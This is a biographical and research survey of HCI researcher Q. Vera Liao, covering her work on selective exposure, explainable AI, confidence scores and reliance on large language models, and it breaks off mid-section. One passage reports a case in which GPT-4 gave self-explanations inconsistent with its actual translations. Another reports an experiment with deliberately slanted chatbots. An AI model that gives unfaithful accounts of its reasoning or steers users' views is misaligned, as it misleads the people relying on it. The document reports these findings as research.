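# Q. Vera Liao: career and research on how people understand and rely on AI

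## Career outline and doctoral research at Illinois

Q. Vera Liao is a human-computer interaction researcher who studies what people need to know about artificial intelligence (AI) systems and when they should rely on them. The online bibliography *Qingzi Vera Liao* lists at least 116 of her papers between 2010 and 2025. Her studies and posts, in order:

- **Tsinghua University**, until about 2009: studies before she moved to the United States.
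- **University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign**, about 2009 to 2016: a master's in human factors, then a PhD in computer science.
- **IBM Research**, about 2016 to 2021: researcher at the T.J. Watson Research Center.
- **Microsoft Research, Montreal**, 2021 to 2025: member, and by the end Principal Researcher, of FATE, the group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI.
- **University of Michigan**, since 2025: associate professor of computer science and engineering.

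Some of these years are approximate. Her Microsoft Research profile lists the earlier stages in order but without dates. In the acknowledgments of her dissertation, *Designing Technologies for Exposure to Diverse Opinions* (2016), Liao thanked her adviser for taking her into his lab seven years earlier, so she was at Illinois by about 2009. The affiliation on her papers changes from IBM to Microsoft in 2021. Michigan Engineering (2025) announced her latest move.

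Four terms recur in her work. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computer systems and how to design those systems for them. Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods for explaining to people why an AI system produced an output or how the system works. Transparency is the broader practice of giving people the information they need to understand an AI system, including explanations, uncertainty, test results and documentation. Reliance is the observable act of adopting an AI output, whereas trust is an attitude. Reliance is appropriate when people adopt correct or otherwise good outputs and reject the rest. Overreliance means adopting bad outputs, and underreliance means rejecting good ones.

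AI hardly figures in her doctoral research, which dealt with how people choose among other people's opinions online.

### Training

Liao began at Illinois in human factors, the study of how to fit equipment and tasks to human abilities. Alex Kirlik was one of the first professors she met there, and he later joined her doctoral committee. Wai-Tat Fu supervised her PhD and chaired the committee. Its other members were Bruce Schatz and Peter Pirolli, a researcher at PARC, the former Xerox laboratory in California. During her studies she also worked with Pirolli at PARC and spent time at IBM Research and at GESIS, a German institute for the social sciences. The university's record dates her dissertation to December 2016.

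Her first papers, from 2010 onwards, compared how older and younger adults judge the credibility of health information online and how user reviews sway those judgments. She returned to the subject of health in one of her dissertation's five studies.

### Selective exposure and the two motives

Selective exposure is the tendency to seek information that supports one's views and avoid information that challenges them. In the psychologist Leon Festinger's classic explanation, evidence against a belief causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having to reconsider, and people avoid it by looking elsewhere. Cass Sunstein and Eli Pariser, among others, warned that the internet would make this easier, because readers could pick their own sources and personalisation software would learn to show them views they already held.

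HCI researchers responded by building news aggregators and discussion sites that showed users opposing views. Liao thought this work had a gap, because the builders usually asked people whether they liked a tool and rarely measured whether anyone read more of the other side. Without such measurements, nobody could say which features worked, or whether a feature that worked on a special debating site would work on Facebook. So she asked which features lead people to read views that challenge their own. She looked for nudges, which are changes to the setting in which people choose that influence behaviour without removing any option.

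Some users of political sites seek out disagreement, however, and decades of laboratory studies had given contradictory results on whether people avoid it. William Hart and colleagues had tried to reconcile these results in a review of 91 studies, from which Liao took a framework of two motives. *Defence motivation* is the desire to protect one's position. Threat, strong commitment and low confidence strengthen it, and this increases selective exposure. *Accuracy motivation* is the desire to understand the matter correctly. It grows when the outcome is important or the information is useful, and it makes reading more balanced.

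Under this framework, a designer should avoid interface features that make readers defensive. The designer might also treat readers differently, since a feature that helps someone who wants the truth may do nothing for someone who doesn't much care. Liao applied the same reasoning to groups, supposing that a group under threat would turn inward more than others.

She did not regard selective exposure as always wrong. She noted that many scholars argue people could not learn without some desire for confirmation, and that like-minded company can give them confidence and enthusiasm for civic life. She described her aim as a "toolbox", and left readers, designers and policy-makers to decide when to use the tools and how to prevent their abuse. This leaves open who decides that a given reader should see more of the other side.

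All five studies first appeared as conference papers between 2013 and 2016. Four appeared at CHI, the main international HCI conference, which the Association for Computing Machinery runs.

### A threatening picture

The first experiment (chapter 3, and CHI 2013) tested both motives at once. Liao recruited 28 people around Champaign-Urbana, a mix of students, university staff and employees in other industries. A week before the session, they filled in a survey on 13 controversial topics. They rated their attitude to each topic on five scales, such as harmful to beneficial. Four questions measured their involvement: how closely the topic related to their core values, how important their view was to them, how interested they were in learning more, and how much they wanted to know the truth regardless of their view. Liao kept eight topics on which opinion and involvement were reasonably balanced,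 including euthanasia and vegetarianism.

In the laboratory, each participant browsed one page per topic. The page showed arguments and reader comments from the website procon.org in two columns, one for each side, and participants opened as many as they liked. Half of the participants saw a threatening picture before each page. For the question of whether violent video games contribute to youth violence, the picture was a photograph of a badly injured teenager, which did not support either side.

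The main measure was a subtraction:

Selective Exposure Index = agreeing items opened − opposing items opened

Zero means balanced reading, and a positive number means selective exposure. For each participant, Liao then split the eight topics into the four with higher involvement and the four with lower involvement.

The picture raised the index (F(1,26) = 9.61, p < 0.01, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the picture had no effect). Nearly all of the increase came from topics that participants cared little about. The two groups differed clearly on those topics (F(1,26) = 10.46, p < 0.01) but hardly at all on topics that participants cared a lot about (F(1,26) = 0.02, p = 0.90). The index was reliably above zero only when participants cared little about the topic and the picture was threatening.

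Participants read both sides of the topics they cared about, but they rated items that agreed with them further above opposing ones than they did on other topics. Their attitudes moved towards the other side on average for both kinds of topic, but moved less when involvement was high (F(1,26) = 12.82, p < 0.01). Designers who want to persuade users therefore cannot measure success only by counting clicks on opposing views.

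Liao found it more alarming that some people held strong views on topics they neither knew nor cared much about. Involvement correlated with knowledge of the topic (r = 0.77) but had almost no relation to how extreme a participant's attitude was (r = −0.06). People with low involvement were also the ones whose reading a picture could narrow.

The study had only 28 participants, so its results call for caution, and its evidence about motives is weaker than its evidence about the picture. Without a threat, people already read the two-column page in a nearly balanced way, so there was little bias left for involvement to reduce, as Liao acknowledged. Her measure of involvement also combined two things that the framework separates. Attachment to one's values should strengthen the motive to defend them, and wanting the truth should strengthen the motive to be accurate, but answers to the two kinds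 of question correlated so strongly (r = 0.84) that she merged them into one score. The experiment therefore does not show whether a wish to be accurate protected the involved readers, or something else that goes with caring about a topic, such as knowing more about it.

### Stars for experts

In her next studies, Liao used the elaboration likelihood model, an account of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. In this model, people with the motivation and ability to think about a message weigh its content (the central route), while others rely on shortcuts such as who is speaking (the peripheral route). Liao likewise divided interface labels into central nudges, which describe what a comment argues, and peripheral nudges, which describe something around it, such as its author's standing. She expected central nudges to work mainly on readers who wanted to be accurate.

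An experiment with 32 participants (chapter 4) supported this. A coloured bar that showed which side a comment took, and how strongly, reduced selective exposure only among people with high accuracy motivation, mainly because it led them to open comments that moderately opposed their views.

For the remaining readers, who were not strongly motivated to be accurate, Liao tried labels showing a source's expertise (chapter 5, and CHI 2014). Earlier psychological research had suggested that people accept messages they agree with from almost anyone, but want an expert before they listen to one they disagree with. If so, the labels should make readers more receptive mainly to opposing views.

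Liao recruited 76 people in an Illinois college town. Their average age was 24, and nearly four-fifths were students. They browsed six topics on ProCon, a discussion site her team had built for the study. Each topic had 32 invented commenters, whose comments the team had taken from real forums and lightly edited. Participants saw one of four versions of the site, with no labels, position bars, stars for expertise, or both bars and stars. Liao told them that the stars came from other users' votes, but she had assigned one, two, four or five stars at random, so commenters with more stars did not write better comments than the others.

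Stars had no detectable effect on overall selective exposure (β = 0.03, p = 0.83, where β is the estimated change in the index). Position bars lowered it. Participants opened on average 0.40 more agreeing than opposing commenters per topic without the bars, and 0.20 fewer with them. The change was small, given that participants opened about five commenters on each topic.

When both labels were shown, selective exposure fell among commenters with four or five stars (β = −0.58, p = 0.04) and rose among those with one or two (β = 0.47, p = 0.05). This happened because participants generally preferred highly rated commenters on both sides, but cared less about the ratings of those on their own side once they could see at a glance who agreed with them. They still preferred highly rated opponents. Adding stars to the position bars therefore steered people towards highly rated opponents, while the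 bars produced the overall shift towards opposing views.

High star ratings also made participants agree more with a comment after reading it, whichever side it took, and think its author more expert. Low ratings lowered their opinion of the author's expertise. Even when star ratings were equal, participants judged people who agreed with them to be more knowledgeable.

Liao took this as a reason to build rating systems that reflect real expertise, but warned that likes and shares on actual platforms come largely from people who already agree, so such cues can favour one side. The stars also made readers more likely to believe what they read, even though they carried no information. A label that gets readers to consider an opposing view can therefore make them accept it more readily than its content deserves, which is close to the problem of overreliance in her later work on AI.

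She found no sign that the effect on reading depended on accuracy motivation (p = 0.71). This fits the idea of a peripheral nudge that works on everybody, but it is weak evidence, because an experiment with 75 usable participants in four groups could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Drug reviews, Snowden and the limits of the framework

The fourth study (chapter 6) moved from politics to medicine. Sixty-seven participants compared patients' reviews of two drugs on behalf of an imaginary friend and favoured confirming reviews mainly when the friend's current drug seemed not to work against a dangerous disease. In that situation, participants read about side effects in a somewhat more balanced way when labels separated comments on effectiveness from comments on side effects, although the direct test was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

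For the fifth study (chapter 7), Liao analysed 1.06 million English-language tweets, from July 2013 to April 2014, about Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Snowden's supporters outnumbered his critics by about eleven to one. The critics mentioned each other 4.6 times as often as group size alone would predict and became relatively more active over time. Retweeting still amplified the majority, and in later weeks it often more than doubled the ratio of supporters' messages to critics'. The critics' behaviour is consistent with the idea that a threatened minority turns inward, but tweets do not show whether anyone felt threatened, and Liao said she could not study the cause directly.

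The medical study raised a difficulty for the framework. A serious illness gives people strong reasons both to want the truth and to fear it, and the framework has no firm rule for which motive will be stronger. In this study, fear seemed to be stronger. Liao discussed the problem in her closing chapter and pointed to rival accounts. Agreeable information may take less mental effort to process, or readers may choose the information they expect to be most useful. She suggested combining these ideas and treating selective exposure as a trade-off between effort and usefulness.

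In the same chapter, Liao speculated that conversational agents, programs that talk with their users, might be well placed to steer what people read and even change their attitudes. She later studied such agents at IBM. In 2024 she returned to selective exposure with a study of search systems built on large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from large amounts of text and produce language in response to a prompt.

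## IBM Research: from chatbots to explanations designed for users

At IBM, Liao worked at the T.J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, where her research moved from chatbots to explainable AI.

### Chatbots for employees

Her IBM research began with the kind of conversational agent she had speculated about at the end of her dissertation. In *What Can You Do?* (2016), Liao, Davis and colleagues reported a 17-day field study of a prototype that helped employees find information for their work. Employees who saw it as a tool preferred answers that looked like search results, while others wanted natural conversation and some personality. The agent's unprompted messages risked interrupting people.

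Chandar, Khazaeni and colleagues, including Liao, argued that new employees were an obvious group to serve because introducing them to a company is so expensive. IBM's chatbot for new employees, Chip, answered questions about benefits or IT help, looked up colleagues, and tried the company's search engine when it had no answer of its own. Shami gave Chip's overall success rate as 70% in *Organizational Acculturation using a Cognitive Assistant*.

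*All Work and No Play?* (CHI 2018), by Liao, Hussain and colleagues, studied how 377 new employees used the chatbot Chip over six weeks. Social remarks, rather than questions about the company, made up 36% of the logged interactions. The team compared these remarks with survey answers to learn whether remarks such as "you are smart" signaled satisfaction and ones such as "shut up" signaled frustration. Many remarks helped predict satisfaction, but some were playful and others served a practical purpose, so designers cannot interpret them as they would the same words between two people. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2019), Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, including Liao, reversed the roles by having a chatbot ask people open-ended survey questions and follow up on their answers.

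Chip's developers had to guess what people would ask it, and they ran repeated pilot studies with 10 to 30 users to find out. Liao's work on explainability started from a similar difficulty, since a team that wants to explain an AI system first needs to know what the system's users want to ask.

### The question bank

By 2019, computer scientists had published hundreds of papers on explainable AI (XAI), and several companies had released free toolkits. Most XAI algorithms reflected their inventors' own idea of a good explanation. A popular kind of explanation lists the features that contributed most to a prediction, such as the sneezing and headache that led a model to predict flu. Such a list may be of little use to a doctor, who already knows the symptoms of flu.

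Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, took an explanation to be an answer to a question, so that the right explanation depends on what the person asked. They built their question bank in three steps:

1. They sorted existing XAI methods by what a user would see: an account of the whole model, reasons for one prediction, a view of how changes to the input alter the prediction, or comparable examples.
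2. They matched each method to the questions it can answer. Brian Lim and Anind Dey had earlier collected types of question about software that reacts to its surroundings, and four of these (how, why, why not and what if) fitted directly. Liao, Gruen and Miller added two more.
3. They added questions about the system's training data, output and performance, which a written description can answer.

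This gave nine categories, each with a leading question and several variants. The table pairs the categories with typical answers, mostly following a later version of the mapping.

| Category | What the user wants to know | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model work overall? | Feature weights, rules or a decision tree that approximate the model |
| Why | Why did this case get this prediction? | The features that contributed most, or similar cases with the same prediction |
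| Why not | Why did it not get a different one? | The features that stand in the way, or typical cases with the other prediction |
| How to be that | What would have to change to get a different prediction? | The smallest changes that would alter it |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering it? | Ranges or rules within which the prediction holds |
| What if | What happens if this feature changes? | A display of the prediction as the feature varies |
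| Performance | How reliable is it? | Test results, known weaknesses, uncertainty for each prediction |
| Data | What did the model learn from? | The source, size, coverage and gaps of the training data |
| Output | What does the output mean, and what is it for? | A description of its scope and intended use |

A method still needs an algorithm before it can work as software. In *Questioning the AI*, a talk named after the paper, Liao used the example of a model that mistakes a husky for a wolf. The question is why the model made the mistake. The method is to highlight the pixels that contributed to it, and LIME and SHAP are two algorithms that can identify those pixels.

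### What 20 designers said

The first version of the bank contained only questions that existing algorithms or documents could answer. To find out what was missing, the three researchers interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, who worked on 16 AI products. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, participants described a product, listed questions its users might ask, and then went through cards showing the bank's categories.

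The interviews produced 170 user questions, and 124 of them (73%) fit the categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as specific to one product. The remaining 24 led to five new forms of question. The missing subjects included how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and how other people have fared with it. Some of the 170 questions came up after the designers had seen the cards, so the 73% may overstate how well the bank would cover questions from people who had never seen the cards.

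Designers often ranked *why* questions highest, and these came up for every product. Users mostly asked them after a surprising result, when they wanted to know why the expected result had not occurred. Standard techniques did not explain this well. One designer complained that LIME would attribute a forecast of poor sales to a garment's boot cut but not answer the obvious next question: "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?" *What if* questions nevertheless ranked low, perhaps because few products offered such explanations and users didn't know to ask for them.

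Performance ranked near the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Designers doubted that accuracy figures meant much to lay users, and they repeatedly dismissed confidence scores because people can't tell from a score what to do. Users wanted to know whether the system was good enough for their purpose and what kind of mistakes it made.

The designers also reported that people want explanations for many reasons. A supply-chain manager who reads that a delivery will be late needs to know why, because a phone call may fix a small problem but not a delay caused by weather. A designer of a clinical tool said doctors disliked a system that only justified its own recommendation ("this is how I do it, take it or leave it"), since they already know how to choose treatments and need help with everything around that choice. But explanations can also interrupt a doctor's work, reveal proprietary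 data, or put users off a sound product because one of its reasons looks wrong.

All 20 designers in the study worked for IBM, mostly on tools for analysis and decision support. They reported what they believed their users wanted, and the users themselves were not asked. The study is therefore better evidence about the problems designers face at one large company than about how often the public asks each kind of question.

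### From a question to a screen

For example, suppose a bank's model turns down an applicant who has a steady income, a short credit history and $15,000 of card debt. The applicant asks a *why* question, so the designer and an engineer might use the mapping to choose SHAP, which calculates how much each feature pushed the prediction up or down. On the screen, the applicant sees a long bar for debt and a shorter one for credit history, both pointing towards refusal, and a bar for income pointing towards approval.

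The chart shows reasons for the prediction, but not what would be enough for the applicant to get the loan. That is a *how to be that* question, and answering it requires an algorithm that searches for the smallest changes that would alter the prediction. The screen might then show that the model would have predicted approval if the applicant's card debt had been below $9,000. The designer also has to stop the algorithm from proposing changes nobody can make, such as being ten years older.

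Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned this reasoning into a four-step procedure in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. They tried it in 2020 with a team building a system for a large hospital. The system predicted patients' risk of events such as unplanned admission.

1. **Collect questions.** Designers ask users what they would want to know from the AI, why, and what a good answer would look like. Nine doctors and research nurses supplied 54 questions.
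2. **Analyse them.** The team groups the questions, decides which groups matter most, and draws up a separate list of what users need the answers for. All nine participants asked *why*, six asked how to lower a patient's risk, five asked about the training data and four about performance. One of the needs was to find the most useful next step in a patient's care.
3. **Match questions to techniques.** Designers and engineers use the mapping guide to choose candidates. For *why*, the hospital team chose a chart of risk factors. For *how to be that*, it chose the Contrastive Explanation Method, an algorithm that finds the features whose change would most alter the prediction.
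4. **Design, test and revise.** The team checks each version against the needs from step 2, preferably with users.

The fourth step revealed that, despite the mapping, the first screen listed past emergency visits and mood disorders among the factors to "eliminate", although no doctor can undo a past visit. A participant had already warned against such advice: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers barred the algorithm from suggesting factors that nobody can change, and the team linked the others to actions a doctor could take, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine or referring a smoker to a support programme.

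These early uses partly supported the question bank. The clinicians' questions largely fitted its categories, although they used medical terms and concerned particular patients. In a second project, on crime analysis, users also configured their own models, and they asked new kinds of questions about data requirements and configuration. The categories therefore suit systems that make a prediction for someone to act on, but need additions for other systems. Neither project compared the process with another way of designing explanations, so neither shows that it leads to better products or decisions. The researchers who created the method also ran the trials.

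### The IBM toolkits

The mapping guide linked each technique to free software, some of it IBM's own. AI Explainability 360 is an open-source collection of explanation algorithms, including the Contrastive Explanation Method. Uncertainty Quantification 360 helps developers estimate and communicate a model's uncertainty. ML Anthology's *Liao, Q. Vera* lists her as one of 20 co-authors on a 2022 paper about the design and impact of the first toolkit, along with her frequent collaborators Rachel Bellamy, Michael Hind, Amit Dhurandhar and Yunfeng Zhang. Daniel Bashir, who interviewed her for The Gradient Podcast, says her work contributed to both toolkits and to Watson Assistant, IBM's commercial chatbot software. Both toolkits were team products, and neither source credits her with a particular component.

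### Do confidence scores and explanations improve decisions?

Advocates of explaining individual predictions often argued that explanations help people judge when to trust a model. An earlier IBM study by Jonathan Dodge, Liao and others had found that such explanations could alert people to an unfair model. But to rely on a model appropriately, people need to tell its good predictions from its bad ones. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran two experiments to test whether explanations help people do this.

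In the first, 72 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they saw eight attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. Beside each attribute was the number of people out of ten with that value who earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, participants did 40 more, gaining five cents for a correct final answer and losing two for a wrong one. They always made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the AI's.

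The experiment combined three conditions to make eight groups of nine people. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was correct on similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the others had to decide without seeing it whether to hand the case over. Half worked with a model that lacked marital status, the most informative attribute, and knew that they had this information and the model didn't. Each person saw equal numbers of cases from five levels of model confidence, so uncertain cases were more common than they would normally be.

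Zhang and colleagues mainly measured how often people chose the AI's answer when it differed from their own or, in the blind groups, who could not see the prediction, how often they let the AI decide. They called this trust, though it measures reliance. Without confidence scores, people relied on the AI about equally at every level of confidence. With scores, they relied on it much more when its confidence was above 80% and, if anything, slightly less when it was below 60% (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < 0.001, for the difference in pattern). This held even in the blind groups. The scores, given as plain frequencies, changed what people did, even though the designers at IBM had dismissed confidence scores as useless to users.

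It did not make the final answers detectably more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. People were also less accurate than the AI on average at every level of confidence, although the gap was narrower when its confidence was low. With only two possible answers, exactly one side is right whenever they disagree, and this leads to a simple identity:

AI accuracy − human accuracy = share of cases where only the AI is right − share of cases where only the person is right

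When people and the AI disagreed, the AI was more likely to be right at every confidence level. A low confidence score showed people that a prediction was doubtful but didn't give them a better alternative. When confidence was high, people and the AI rarely disagreed, so relying on the AI more could correct few mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that people and the AI had largely the same "error boundaries", meaning they tended to fail on the same cases. Better-calibrated reliance should help more when a person knows something the model does not. The groups that saw marital status, which the model lacked, were a weak test of this because the model was almost as accurate without it (83% against 84%).

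The second experiment replaced the confidence score with a SHAP chart of how each attribute contributed to the prediction. The researchers compared nine new participants with two groups of nine from the first experiment. Reliance with the chart did not differ detectably from reliance with no information (p = 0.66), and it was clearly lower than with confidence scores (p < 0.001). The chart did not improve final accuracy either.

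In principle, the chart shows uncertainty, because contributions that nearly cancel out indicate low confidence in the prediction. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people without training in machine learning checked only whether the main reason made sense. Marital status was often the main reason, and it always seemed sensible, regardless of the model's confidence.

The experiment had only nine people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and a different chart might have worked better. It also tested lay people on an artificial task with one simple kind of model. The 2020 result cast doubt on a common assumption about explanations but did not settle the matter. Liao later ran experiments at Microsoft on explanations from LLMs.

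Its more lasting contribution may be a warning that improved decisions in such studies can go together with overreliance. In an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. People accepted more of the AI's advice, whether it was correct or not, and their accuracy rose because the AI was usually correct.

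### Social transparency

A person who needs information that a model lacks may be able to get it from colleagues. Interviews with designers for the question bank had suggested that some users might want to hear about other people's experience with a system. In 2021, *Expanding Explainability* developed this idea into "social transparency". Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech wrote the paper with Liao, Michael Muller and Justin Weisz of IBM.

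Social transparency means showing how other people in an organisation have dealt with an AI system's recommendations. This doesn't require changing the model. In four workshops, 21 people from eight technology companies settled on showing who did what, when and why for each past case. A record might show that a named sales director rejected the recommended price and that the sale went through, along with the date and a comment giving the reason.

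The team then interviewed 29 people who used or built AI systems, mainly in sales, cybersecurity and health care. Each played a salesperson who had to quote a price for software. After seeing the AI's recommendation of $100 and the factors behind it, they named a price and rated their confidence in it out of ten. Then they saw a summary of past sales and the records of three colleagues, and answered again.

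After seeing the records, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Several participants said they now trusted the AI less and their own judgement more. They had learnt things missing from the model's data, such as the pandemic's effect on clients, and had seen that a director was willing to sell below cost to keep a customer. Participants ranked what colleagues did and why they did it as the most useful information, well ahead of who the colleagues were and when they acted.

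These figures do not show that participants made better decisions, because the scenario had no correct price, there was no comparison group, and everyone saw the same three invented colleagues. Participants may have learnt something useful or just copied a director. Liao's doctoral experiment with random stars had already shown that a sign of someone's standing can sway people even when it carries no information. Ehsan and colleagues called their findings formative and reported that participants worried about groupthink. Participants also feared that employers could use the records for surveillance, that long lists of comments would overwhelm readers, and that busy experts such as oncologists would not bother to write them.

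The team designed the idea for price-prediction software, but *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) applies it to LLMs, on the grounds that records of what people did with an AI's output can be useful even when nobody can see inside the model.

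## Microsoft Research, 2021 to 2025: transparency for large language models

Liao joined the FATE group at Microsoft Research in Montreal in 2021. According to Microsoft Research's *FATE*, the group aims to understand the limits of computational systems and their effects on people, including how they amplify bias and discrimination, and draws on sociology, anthropology and law as well as HCI.

In 2022 Liao organised a CHI panel on the harms of language technology with Su Lin Blodgett and Alexandra Olteanu, her colleagues in Montreal. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, of Microsoft Research in New York, wrote a research agenda with Liao and worked on two of the three experiments described below. Sunnie S. Y. Kim, a doctoral student at Princeton, led both and did most of the first as a Microsoft intern. Ziang Xiao, who had worked with Liao on survey chatbots and was by then at Johns Hopkins University,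 studied search and evaluation with her.

### Why LLMs made transparency harder

Most research on explainable AI had dealt with models that do one job, such as the hospital model in Liao's IBM work. An LLM accepts almost any text and can answer questions, summarise documents or write code. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) asked how much of the earlier research would apply to LLMs.

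Liao and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan argue that transparency should give people a functional understanding of a model (what it does) or a mechanistic one (how it does it), depending on each person's goal.

Liao and Vaughan name seven obstacles to transparency. Nobody, including the developers, can foresee everything an LLM can do, and its answers to the same prompt can vary. No technique gives a complete picture of what such a large model has learnt or how it reaches an answer. Companies keep training data and model parameters secret, and changing that may take regulation. Developers also combine LLMs with other components, such as a conventional search engine or a shopping service, so understanding the model is not enough to understand the product. The people affected are more varied than before, and many of them have a mistaken idea of what an LLM is. Companies are also under pressure to release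 products quickly.

People need different information even about a single product. Before building on a model, the developers of an LLM-based search engine want to know how it performed in tests. An auditor needs results for the finished search engine, because further training or built-in instructions may have changed the model's behaviour. A user wants to know whether to believe an answer, and a public figure who never uses the product may still care how it describes them. Liao was also studying what designers need when they work with ready-made models such as GPT, according to Microsoft's *Vera Liao*.

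In the agenda, Liao and Vaughan review four established approaches and find difficulties with each. The first is model reporting, the publication of documents that describe a model's inputs, training data, intended uses and test results. For an LLM, even the range of inputs and outputs is hard to state. Providers often publish sample prompts and answers instead, and they can choose flattering ones. Liao and Vaughan recommend interactive reports that let people try a model on their own material.

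A second approach is to publish evaluation results. The BIG-bench test collection contains more than 200 tasks from more than 400 researchers, which makes its results hard for an outsider to interpret. Other evaluations give LLMs exams written for people, such as the bar exam, but it is unclear what passing shows about a model. Liao and Vaughan thought researchers were neglecting a more basic question: "Who is the evaluation targeted at and for what purpose?"

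The third approach is explanation. Anyone can ask an LLM why it gave an answer, but its reply may not describe the process that produced the answer. Liao and Vaughan cite an example from Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues. GPT-4 translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese using the masculine form of "doctor" and explained that this form was the default. It then listed teachers among the professions whose default form is feminine. In a new session, it translated "The teacher is here" using the masculine form of "teacher" and again said that the masculine was the default.

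The last approach is to communicate uncertainty. An LLM calculates a probability for each word or fragment it might produce next, but this is not the probability that its answer is true. If a correct answer has many synonyms, each one may get a low probability. In an earlier experiment by Liao, Vaughan and others, 30 programmers used an LLM that completed their code. Highlighting the fragments with the lowest probability did little to help them. They worked faster when the tool highlighted the fragments that programmers were most likely to edit, as predicted by a separate model trained on past edits.

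Liao and Vaughan also warn that information people cannot use may give them a false sense of control, or shift responsibility from companies to users. Their paper consists mainly of open questions, which they do not rank by importance. Liao investigated a few of them in her next experiments.

### Chat search and one-sided questions

The first experiment was about selective exposure, the subject of her dissertation. A chatbot that summarises many documents could broaden what people read, since they no longer choose which documents to open. But people tend to write to a chatbot in full sentences, which may carry more of their own opinions. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested which effect was stronger.

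They recruited 115 people in the United States through Prolific, an online pool of study participants. Each person researched universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or student debt relief, made at least three queries and wrote a short essay. Forty used a conventional search engine, 38 used a chatbot built on GPT-4, and 37 used the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems searched the same 47 documents, with the two sides about equally represented. The main measure was again a subtraction:

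Confirmatory querying = share of queries favouring one's own view − share favouring the opposite view

It averaged 1.5% with the search engine, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave links (p = 0.01). Afterwards, everyone rated one new article on each side. On a five-point scale, chatbot users agreed with the article on their own side 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with the opposing one, while the gap for search engine users was 0.8 points. However, the chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided, and their stated opinions did not shift detectably.

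The evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Participants made only three or four queries each, so the difference was about half a query per person. The measure also leaves out what people chose to read. Search engine users opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that did not, which would have counted as selective exposure under the index in Liao's dissertation. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that they had no comparable measure of reading for the two kinds of system.

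In a second experiment, the researchers gave 148 new participants a chatbot that either supported or opposed their existing view. They slanted the chatbot through both its instructions and the documents it searched. The 75 chatbot users from the first experiment served as the neutral group.

Confirmatory querying averaged 42.9% with a supportive chatbot, 15.6% with a neutral one and 12.3% with an opposing one (p < 0.001). The neutral group was recruited in an earlier round, so the most reliable comparison is between the supportive and opposing chatbots. Participants noticed when a chatbot was biased against their views, but they did not rate a supportive chatbot as significantly more biased than a neutral one (p = 0.13).

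A chatbot that opposed people's views hardly changed their queries. It may have made their essays more balanced (p = 0.05), although participants could have been repeating the material it gave them. Liao had once expected conversational agents to steer readers. In this study they did so mainly by reinforcing existing views. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had found a broader influence in 2023, when people who used a slanted writing assistant moved towards its opinion.

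### Putting doubt into words

Liao's research at IBM had found that showing people a model's numerical confidence scores affected when they relied on it. An LLM can also express doubt in ordinary language. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested whether this reduces overreliance by asking 404 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions.

Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and the fourth had no AI. Everyone could search the internet. The researchers had obtained the answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and lightly edited them. They chose questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw the answers without any expression of doubt. For the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third,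 half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results do not establish that the first person works better. But participants were less willing to use the system with first-person hedges (an average of 2.9 out of 5) than with impersonal ones (3.4), so a company might be reluctant to adopt first-person hedges even though their benefit was clearer.

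The hedges appeared at random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. They still helped, probably because the AI was wrong half the time, which made almost any extra caution worthwhile. Liao's doctoral experiment with random stars, by contrast, had shown that an uninformative signal can mislead people. When the AI was wrong, people who never saw hedges answered correctly 33% of the time, while those in the first-person group did so 52% of the time when the AI's answer was hedged and 44% when it wasn't. This suggests that the hedges made people more careful in general. Random hedging would help less in a mostly accurate system and could discourage people from accepting correct answers.

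People without the AI did slightly better than any other group and took less time than those whose AI never hedged. They used their own internet searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group whose AI never hedged. This result, too, depends on an AI that was right only half the time.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a much larger effect of wording. People relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". In Kim and colleagues' first-person group, agreement was 73% for hedged answers and 80% for unhedged ones. The hedges in Kim and colleagues' study led into a full answer with links, and used "it seems" where the other study used "maybe". Either difference could have weakened the warning.

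### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An LLM usually adds details that support its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which Liao co-wrote with Kim, Vaughan and two other researchers, calls these details an explanation, even if they don't describe how the model reached the answer.

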